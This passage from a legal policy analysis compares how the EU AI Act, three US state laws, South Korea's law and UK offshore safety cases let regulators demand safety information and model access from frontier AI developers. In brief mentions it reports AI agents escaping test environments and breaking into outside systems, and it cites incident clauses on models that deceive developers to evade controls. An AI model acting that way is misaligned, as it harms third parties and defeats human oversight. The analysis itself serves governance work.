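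Article 75a, however, covers certain AI systems, such as a chatbot whose provider also developed the underlying model. Article 91 covers the models themselves and provides for only one kind of request. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply. Based on the text of the Act, a request under Article 91 is therefore binding, whatever the request is called.

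A developer could still argue against a fine for not replying, because Article 91 requires the letter to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not the fine for failing to reply. Article 92 does require a request for access to mention the fine for refusing it. The Commission can fine a developer for not replying even if the letter doesn't mention it, since Article 101 expressly allows this. But if the letter used the wording of Article 75a and stated that the company need not reply, the Commission could hardly fine the company for relying on that statement.

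The Commission may also be more lenient in practice than the law requires. Euractiv reported that if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission sends a second one, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too. Article 91 does not require the second request. A company should treat a simple request about a model as an obligation, but expect a reminder before a penalty.

### Testing a model under Article 92

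The AI Office can evaluate a model itself to assess compliance, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate EU-wide risks from a model with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* provides for such an investigation "in particular" after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. This wording means that the AI Office can also act without an alert, although Christoph describes the alert as though it were a condition. Before evaluating a model on either ground, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states.

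The Commission can then request access through an API (an interface through which software sends prompts to a model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 fills in the details. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves began to apply. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools and components that the Commission needs, the conditions and the time limit. It may also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, so that a provider cannot comply by opening an account too slow to run thousands of tests. Depending on the aims of the evaluation, the access may include:

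- an API;
- internal access, up to and beyond what the provider's own employees have;
- source code;
- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it.

The provider must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A safeguard that makes the model refuse dangerous requests could be such a constraint if the testers want to know what the model can do without it. The Commission could then argue that the provider must supply a version with that safeguard switched off.

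The Commission can rely on express wording, whereas American officials would have to stretch a power to inspect property to get the same access. The Commission's case is weakest for model weights, which Article 92 does not mention. A provider could argue that the legislators intended access to go no further than source code, but that seems unpersuasive, because the article gives source code as an example of a wider category, and testers sometimes need the weights to examine how a model works internally. The regulation also requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so a provider could reasonably offer supervised access on its own servers and object to handing over a copy unless the Commission explained why it needed one.

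Disabled logging may cause more friction. The Commission can require the provider to switch off measures that record what the Commission's testers do, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and train its model to pass, or work out what the Commission suspects. But companies also use logs to detect the theft of their model weights. If the Commission ordered logging turned off around a company's most valuable files, it would have to explain in the order why a narrower measure, such as logs that only a separate security team could read, would not be enough. In May 2026 the Commission's spokesperson promised that it would take the necessary security precautions with any model it could access, but gave no details, The Decoder reported.

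Staff shortages may limit the power more than the law does. Christoph writes that the unit overseeing models with systemic risk is small and that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. He cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

Article 75a gives officials the right to enter a company's premises, question staff and seal offices, but it does so for AI systems. None of the articles on models gives a right of entry. An internal assistant that a developer builds on its own model might count as an AI system. Even then, the AI Office may use these powers only to enforce the duties that apply to systems, and the extensive duties for high-risk uses do not begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

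### Required changes and the interim power

If the documents or tests reveal a problem, the Commission can request measures under Article 93 and can fine a provider that ignores a request under Article 101. It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (the latter requires non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the Union). If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can ask for mitigation. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. A provider may offer commitments on mitigation during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

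The power to order compliance does not mention Article 55, which is odd because that article contains the law's heaviest duties. If a provider has never run adversarial tests, the Commission can fine it but cannot clearly order it to run them. The Commission would have to evaluate the model first and then call for mitigation, or go straight to restricting the model, which Article 93 requires only to be necessary and appropriate. The prospect of a fine may be enough to make most providers run the tests.

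Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation says the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs an urgent reason, such as a risk of serious damage to health or safety, and a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the AI Act. Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 of the Act don't mention interim measures, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could give itself this power.

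The Commission based the regulation on Article 92(6), which requires it to set out detailed arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which requires it to set out detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order that keeps a product off the market is neither part of an evaluation nor a safeguard for the company, and the Commission would issue it before the proceedings described in Article 101(6) had begun. Under EU law, an implementing act may specify how a statute applies but may not amend or supplement it. A committee of member states approved the text, according to the regulation's preamble, but the committee could not add to the powers the legislators had delegated.

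Other EU laws make the omission look deliberate. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, contains an express power to order interim measures, in much the same words as Article 5(3). When legislators gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems in July 2026, they wrote its powers to inspect, investigate and impose penalties into the AI Act itself.

The Commission could cite Camera Care v Commission (1980) as a precedent. In that case, the Court of Justice allowed it to order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them, because its power to end infringements might otherwise be used too late to be effective. The Commission could argue that its power to restrict or withdraw a model under Article 93 implies a power to do so provisionally, and that Article 5(3) merely regulates how it uses that power. This argument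 is serious, but the court in Camera Care was filling a gap in an old regulation, and legislators have since shown that they can grant the power explicitly when they want to.

The case against Article 5(3) therefore looks somewhat stronger, though no court has decided it. The Commission also has a practical reason not to rely on Article 5(3), since Article 101 lists fines for ignoring a measure under Article 93 but none for ignoring an interim order. In an emergency, it would be safer for an official to request a restriction directly under Article 93.

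### The size of the fine

Published accounts of the fines give different percentages, so it is worth going to the text. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets one ceiling for providers of general-purpose models: 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to four kinds of breach:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act;
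- failing to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failing to comply with a measure under Article 93;
- refusing access for an evaluation.

Article 101 sets no lower maximum for refusing information or access, although Christoph gives one of 1% or 7.5 million euros. Those figures match Article 99(5), which covers misleading information about AI systems. The 7% maximum in some reports applies to prohibited uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, not to refusing requests for documents.

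For the developer in the example, the percentage applies and the maximum fine is 300 million euros. For a company with a turnover of 300 million euros, 3% would be 9 million, so the fixed amount applies and the maximum is 15 million euros, or 5% of its turnover. The fixed amount applies to any company with a turnover below 500 million euros, so among these companies, those with smaller turnovers face a higher maximum in proportion to their size.

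These are maximums, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. It must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Before imposing a fine, it must send preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to submit written observations, which may run to 50 pages plus evidence. This 21-day minimum does not apply earlier, when a developer has to answer a request under Article 91 or open its model to testers.

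A fine may not make a company comply. For AI systems, the Digital Omnibus allows periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company refuses. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments when it describes how to set the amount, but it only grants a power to fine. A company that refused to give access to its model might therefore pay once and then argue that the Commission could not impose a daily penalty. The Commission could then issue a new request and a new fine, or restrict the model.

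### Models that stay inside the company

All these powers concern providers of general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines to exclude models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes from this exclusion, and a similar one in Article 2(8), that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. A developer that keeps a model for its own employees would say that it has no customers for the model and has not placed it on any market.

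The argument for covering internal models starts from recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider also places a model on the market if it builds the model into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service. A model used for purely internal processes is exempt only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights, and the model does not have systemic risk. A frontier model has systemic risk, so the exception does not apply however the company uses it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

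Other parts of the Act also suggest that it concerns models before their release. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers also have to notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models. This requirement would make little sense if the Act concerned only released models.

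Both sides' arguments have weaknesses. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot extend the law beyond it. This recital also applies only if the provider puts a system into service, which under the Act includes "own use in the Union". If only employees in California use the model, the Commission would struggle to show that this condition is met. Developers rely on an exclusion for research and development, but much internal use is neither, such as when an employee in Dublin uses a model to handle customers' invoices.

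The hardest case is a company that uses an unreleased model to do AI research. The definition excludes models "used for" research and development, and a developer could argue that this includes a model that writes code for its successor. Article 2(8) is narrower and excludes research, testing or development concerning AI systems or models before release. The Commission could say that both exclusions cover work on the unreleased model but not work that the model does for the company. That reading fits the exclusions' purpose better, since legislators wanted to leave experiments alone and routine use at scale is not an experiment. But the wording also allows the developer's reading, and no court has ruled on the question.

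In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented such incidents as the first test of the new rules. A developer could answer any enquiry by saying that the incidents happened during testing, because Article 2(8) excludes testing before release from the rules. The exclusion does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to planned trials, and an accidental escape from a test environment is hard to describe as one.

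The Commission has a better argument if the model is a version of one already on sale. Its 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider builds on the same large training run as a single model, so a company that has released one version may also have duties for an internal one. For a model from an entirely new training run, the Commission would have to rely on the recital.

### The example demand under the AI Act

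The table assumes that the Act covers the model and that it has systemic risk.

| Part of the demand | Provision | Can the Commission require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test results | Articles 53, 55 and 91 | Yes |
| New safety case | Articles 55 and 91 | The reasoning, yes; a single document in the form of a safety case is arguable |
| Access for outside testers | Article 92 and Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Yes, if the AI Office has consulted the Board, has a ground for an evaluation, and the Commission appoints the testers |
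| Penalty for refusal | Article 101 | A fine of up to 300 million euros |

The Commission could not safely request all three items in one letter if it only wanted to check compliance. It may evaluate a model for that purpose only when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, and it cannot know that until the developer replies. If it were investigating a systemic risk, it could ask for everything at once, but it would still need a separate decision requesting access, with the technical details that the implementing regulation requires.

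For a model that only employees use, the official should first ask which training run the model came from, who uses it and for what, and whether any of those users work in the Union, because these facts bear on whether the Act applies. The developer might refuse to answer even these questions by arguing that it is not a provider of that model. But a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros very likely has other models on the EU market. The Commission can ask how the company secures and monitors those models, and the answers may show whether the internal model shares their training run or their safeguards.

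## Writing filing and audit duties into statute

Under the AI Act, a provider usually has to send the Commission a document only if the Commission requests it. Three US states have instead created filing duties, which require developers to send documents to a public body without being asked. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays its heaviest duties by another year.

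New York and Illinois borrowed much of the text of California's SB 53, which was a compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a group of experts. SB 53 puts their recommendations into law. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls the result "very light-touch" and says it relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. All three laws make companies publish much more than they file, and none expressly lets officials demand the test results behind those documents.

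### Which developers the laws cover

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" must also, together with its affiliates, have had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, and most duties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers.

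Neither threshold depends on whether the model is released. The developer in the example, whose unreleased model might escape the AI Act, comes under SB 53 as soon as it starts a training run of that size. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It would probably cover an internal model that employees use from a Manhattan office.

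### What companies publish and what they file

Large developers have to publish a "frontier AI framework", a company-wide policy on catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework has to explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from its own use of its models.

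The company must then follow its framework, and breaking it is punishable.

A developer that releases a new model must also publish a transparency report. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card, the technical description that many companies already publish at release, can serve as the report. A company that uses a model only internally does not have to publish a report, because all three laws define deployment as making the model available to a third party.

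A large developer must separately send the state a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer set that schedule, while New York's regulator has to agree to it. These summaries are exempt from public records laws, so a company can be franker in them than on its website.

The word "any" means that a company with no assessment has nothing to summarise, just as a company with no red-team results would have had nothing to send under the 2024 federal proposal. A company that promises in its framework to assess internal use breaks the law if it doesn't, but it decides how much to promise. If OpenAI is right that SB 53 lets it assess internal models only in some cases, California could receive a short summary or none for a model the company uses every day.

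Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured, so an escape like the July attack on Hugging Face would need to qualify under another clause. The most likely one covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.

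New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement naming the company's owners, offices and contacts. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current one. This is close to a permission regime, but the developer only has to file the statement, and the agency does not have to accept or approve it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
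|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Published | Framework; report on each released model | Framework; report on each released model | Framework; report on each released model; redacted audit report |
| Filed routinely | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The same summaries; disclosure statement every two years | The same summaries; yearly disclosure statement; redacted audit report |
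| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

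In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the last row. The agencies in New York and Illinois can themselves charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement. The staggered start dates for Illinois are from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which lists the framework and audits as the duties that begin in 2028. The statute sets no later date for incident reports or internal-use summaries, so those appear to start in 2027.

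### Who can see the evidence

SB 53 has no clause that lets an official who doubts a developer's quarterly summary demand the full assessment. The developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law does not expressly give the Office of Emergency Services access to it.

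The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, gives the usual description of the law, which is that it trusts companies to design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to verify what they claim. That description fits the statute's trust in companies better than its means of verification, which are incident reports, a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and protection for employees who report serious dangers or breaches to the attorney general. An employee who has read the full assessment may be the state's best chance of learning that a summary leaves something out.

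Ziosi accepts that California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report also treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so these questions should at least reach the people who have to answer them.

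Older laws give attorneys general investigative powers. In California, sections 11180 and 11181 of the Government Code allow the attorney general to subpoena documents and testimony when investigating possible violations of state law. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law provides a similar power to investigate repeated or persistent illegality in business. An attorney general could use either power to obtain the full assessment behind a suspicious summary. But these powers are for investigating suspected breaches, and they don't give the agencies that receive the filings authority to inspect developers.

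New York's regulator could go further by making rules. The New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets the new office adopt regulations to implement the Act and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Its examples include providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. A rule requiring full risk assessments, with test results attached, would fit that wording fairly well.

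The office's power to require a safety case is less certain. The office could argue that an explanation of why a model is safe enough is the kind of information that promotes safety. A developer would answer that the examples are modest, that "reporting" means passing on what the company already knows, and that "may consider" is odd wording for a power to demand new analysis. A rule requiring developers to give outside testers access to their models would be hard to defend, since giving access is neither reporting nor publication.

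The office might also try to require safety information through the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". Read literally, that phrase could allow this, and a company that left the information out could not lawfully operate its model in New York. But the rest of the section concerns ownership, addresses and contacts, so a court would probably limit the phrase to details of that kind, which makes the rulemaking section the safer basis.

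### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies annual independent audits as the law's main difference from the other two laws. New York's bill also had an audit requirement until its sponsors removed it in an earlier amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

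Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The developer can insist on security measures, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises without taking notes or copies.

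The auditor writes a report on whether the company substantially complied, explaining any material deviations and assessing its internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. Both may also request access to the report, but the company can redact that version too. This right to request access is the only provision in the three laws that obliges a developer to produce a safety document on request, and it provides little that the company has not already published.

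Illinois legislators may have expected the state to obtain unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers. The Act exempts these documents from freedom of information requests if the state comes to possess them, but does not specify how the state would get them. The company must keep the full report for as long as others use the model and for five years afterward, so the attorney general could try to obtain it in a lawsuit.

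An audit under SB 315 tests compliance with the section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor checks whether the framework covers the required topics and whether the company followed it. Nothing requires the auditor to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, so a company with a weak framework could follow it and pass. On this basis, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, complains that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. The complaint is fair for the three state laws, but it goes too far if it includes the EU, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and the Commission can judge whether they have.

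Even so, the Illinois auditor will see material that outsiders currently do not. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case did not have the hazard analysis that should have supported it. An auditor could insist on reading such an analysis if it were needed to check whether a company had followed its own framework. It is unclear whether enough competent auditors will exist by 2028. ARI says that an independent private market for this work does not yet exist and wants government to do the work first. Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with who might be trusted to do it.

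### South Korea's national filing duty

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, combines routine filing with a power to investigate. Article 32 applies only to AI systems above a threshold of training compute, which the implementing decree sets at 10²⁶ operations. The decree also considers how advanced the system is and how seriously it could affect people's safety and rights, so compute alone does not bring a system under the article. A company responsible for a covered system must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

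Article 40 lets the ministry that receives the filings investigate beyond what a company files, a power the American states left out. If the ministry discovers or suspects a breach of these duties, it can order the company to hand over relevant materials or send officials to investigate. If it confirms a breach, it can order the company to stop or correct it. This power is narrower than the Commission's because the ministry must at least suspect a breach, while the Commission can ask for whatever it needs to assess compliance.

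The penalties are very small. A company that defies a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), and the Act sets no separate fine for failing to submit the safety results. The government also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not impose fines and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths. The example demand might also fall outside the Act, which covers conduct abroad only if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Such an effect would be hard to show for a foreign developer that keeps its model in-house.

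### Choices for anyone drafting a filing duty

A compute threshold is useful because a developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross it. But it does not directly measure danger, and engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing. Legislators can respond by updating the threshold. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

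Revenue thresholds protect small companies from paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to risk. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product could train a very capable model and remain exempt from the duties for large developers. Using the previous year's revenue also means that the duties reach a fast-growing company some months late. A threshold based on spending on AI development would cover the laboratory with no sales, but it would lead to disputes about which expenses count.

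Legislators deciding what the documents must contain face the choice between principles and rules that Schuett and colleagues described. All three states mostly let the company write its own rules and then hold it to them. This approach suits a field in which test methods change every few months, and it makes careful companies' promises enforceable. It also encourages vague promises, because the attorney general can sue a company that breaks a specific one. A company can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. New York tries to limit vagueness by requiring a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California asks only how it "approaches" each one.

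A filing duty is easier to enforce when the statute fixes what the filing must contain. Anyone can check whether a transparency report lists the supported languages, for example, although that list reveals little about safety. To get something close to a safety case, legislators could specify the questions each filing must answer and let the developer choose the methods. The law might require each filing to state the safety claim, the tests and safeguards that support it, the main assumptions, and what would show that the claim was wrong. The developer could then change its tests the next year, and readers could still compare the two filings.

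Routine filing gives an agency information before officials know what to ask for, and they do not have to justify each request. It tends to produce summaries, because neither side wants to exchange every test log four times a year. Filing on request lets officials obtain the particular log that matters, but they must first suspect that it exists. Legislators could add filing on request to the state laws with one sentence requiring developers to supply the assessment behind a summary when the agency asks for it. The agency would then need secure storage and staff able to understand the material, which may be one reason legislators required only summaries.

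### The threat of federal preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld certain federal broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law violates the Constitution, for instance by compelling speech, or conflicts with existing federal law. Companies have to comply with a state law until a court agrees or Congress preempts it.

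The more serious threat comes from Congress, though it has weakened considerably in recent months. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined audits, transparency and incident reporting with a three-year preemption of state rules. It remains a draft. On 23 July they introduced its core provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

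Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the size of the developer. As introduced, the bill has three levels:

- Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Large developers, defined by thresholds of $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly independent audit.
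- Very large developers, with thresholds of $5 billion and $10 billion, would in addition retain a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously. Only about five companies would qualify.

The bill defines incidents more broadly than the state laws do, because losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model, including its internal use, after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. But it gives the department no subpoena power or general power to demand documents. An official who received a worrying incident report could order the company to stop using the model but could not order it to hand over the test logs. Section 705 and the FTC's powers would remain the federal government's main ways to get that evidence.

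Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the clause would override. But on 19 November, Trahan published a plan to turn the clause into a federal floor, which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one. By 29 November she had not released the new text.

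A federal floor would also create disputes. A federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would plainly override California's weaker 15-day deadline. But if federal audits differed in scope from Illinois' audits, it would be harder to say which were more protective, and a company facing both would have a reason to ask a court. The states have prepared for some of these conflicts. California and New York can let a company meet their incident reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois allows the same for its whole Act, but only if the federal standard includes comparable audits.

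The bill has little time left, because any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January has to start again. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, would reject federal standards that bar states from setting stricter ones, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would set minimum standards that states could exceed.

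Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any federal law as uncertain because President Trump can veto what the new Congress passes. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that states may move faster. A developer planning for 2027 should assume that all three state laws will apply to it, and should monitor the courts as well as Congress.

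### The example demand under SB 53 and SB 315

Suppose the Office of Emergency Services in California, or its counterpart in Illinois, sends the letter. Suppose also, as in the table, that the internal model exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The company's annual turnover of 10 billion euros is far above the revenue threshold.

| Part of the demand | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing test results | No; the state is entitled only to a summary of internal-use risk assessments | No; the same summary, plus a redacted audit report from 2028 |
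| New safety case | No | No |
| Access for outside testers | No | No |
| Penalty for ignoring the letter | None under this law | None under this law |
| Penalty for failing to file the summary | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

The company can therefore decline all three requests if its regular filings are in order. The 30-day deadline has no legal effect either, because the filing schedule sets when the summary is due. An official who wants an answer should first compare the letter with the company's published framework. If the framework says that the company writes a safety case before using a model extensively in-house, failing to write one breaches the law. So does breaking a promise in the framework to let outside evaluators test internal models. The attorney general could seek a penalty for such a breach, but neither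 law would give the state a right to read the safety case or choose the testers. In Illinois, the attorney general could not seek this penalty until 2028.

An auditor in Illinois might need the test results to check whether the developer assessed the model as its framework requires. The duty to provide "materials" clearly covers those results. It probably does not cover a user account for running new tests, since the auditor's task is to examine what the developer did. The auditor works under a contract with the developer, so the agency cannot use the audit to send in its own team.

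Neither law says how to count violations when a company stops filing. If each missed quarterly summary counts separately, the penalties for a year without filing would be up to $4 million in California and $10 million in Illinois. Even the larger sum is about 0.1% of this developer's turnover, whereas the Commission could fine it 3%. The company could afford to pay, and might worry more about the public lawsuit, particularly if the attorney general used the case to obtain the assessments that the agency never received.

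## Making release depend on an accepted safety case

If a developer stops sending California its summaries of internal-use risks, the attorney general has to notice, sue and prove a breach, and the developer can keep using its model in the meantime. A permission regime removes that advantage because a developer may not start until a public body has accepted its safety case. The regulator does not have to demand a missing safety case, and to prove an offence it only has to show that the developer went ahead without acceptance, not that the model is dangerous.

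Since the 1990s, Britain has required offshore oil and gas operators to have a safety case accepted before they can operate, and China does something similar for public chatbots. The American proposals for frontier AI are mostly weaker. One would make release depend on cooperating with government testers but not on the test results, and a draft from Anthropic would leave a model in use until the government persuaded a judge to stop it.

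### The inquiry into Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed a safety valve from its pipework for maintenance. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He found that government inspections had been too superficial to test how the operator managed safety.

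The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. The central one would require each operator to show the regulator, in a safety case, that it had identified and controlled the major hazards on its platform. Cullen also wanted to move responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

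The first regulations followed in 1992. The *Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* replaced them but continued to recognise cases that HSE had accepted under the old rules. No later accident on a British platform has killed nearly as many people. It is hard to say how much safety cases contributed to this, because operators also changed their equipment, training and shutdown systems after the disaster.

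### How an offshore safety case gains acceptance

The main rules today are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. The operator prepares the safety case for a production platform, and the owner prepares it for other installations, such as mobile drilling rigs.

Long before a new platform starts running, its operator sends the authorities a design notification, early enough to change the design if they comment within three months. The operator also appoints an independent verifier to examine the parts whose failure could cause a major accident. Once the operator has sent the notification, the permission regime lets the authorities demand a copy of any document they consider relevant to preparing the safety case, with at least 14 days to reply.

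The operator bears the burden of proof from the start. In the safety case, it has to "demonstrate" that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the likelihood and effects of each accident, and taken or planned suitable measures. It also has to show that its management system can keep the platform within the law.

The operator submits the case at least six months before it begins operating, and a rig owner at least three months before moving the rig into British waters to work there. For oil and gas, the case goes to HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly, who can shorten these periods. They can also ask for more information or changes to the case, and the company must comply. Regulation 17 sets no date by which they must decide, so silence does not count as acceptance.

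The regulations do not define acceptance, but HSE has traditionally distinguished it from approval. When HSE accepts a safety case, it is satisfied with the company's approach to finding and controlling hazards, but it does not certify the platform as safe or take over responsibility for it. An operator whose platform exploded could not defend itself by pointing to the acceptance.

Once the authorities have accepted the case, the operator must follow the safety procedures described in it, and failing to do so is an offence. There is a defence if following them would have endangered people and the operator had no time to revise the case. The operator must also:

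- review the case thoroughly at least every five years, or when the authorities direct it to;
- revise the case when it makes a material change to the platform, usually sending the revision three months ahead, and wait for acceptance before the revision takes effect;
- make any revision the authorities direct, for which they must give reasons and at least 28 days.

If the authorities reject a directed revision, they can suspend the whole case, and the platform must stop operating. They can also prohibit operation if they think the measures in a case do not meet the legal requirements.

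Operating without an accepted case is punishable by up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. A company can appeal to the Secretary of State against a refusal, but the refusal stands until the appeal ends, so the company bears the cost of any delay. The Secretary of State also takes part in the original oil and gas decision, so anyone copying this arrangement for AI might prefer appeals to go to an independent tribunal.

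### Conditions in a nuclear site licence

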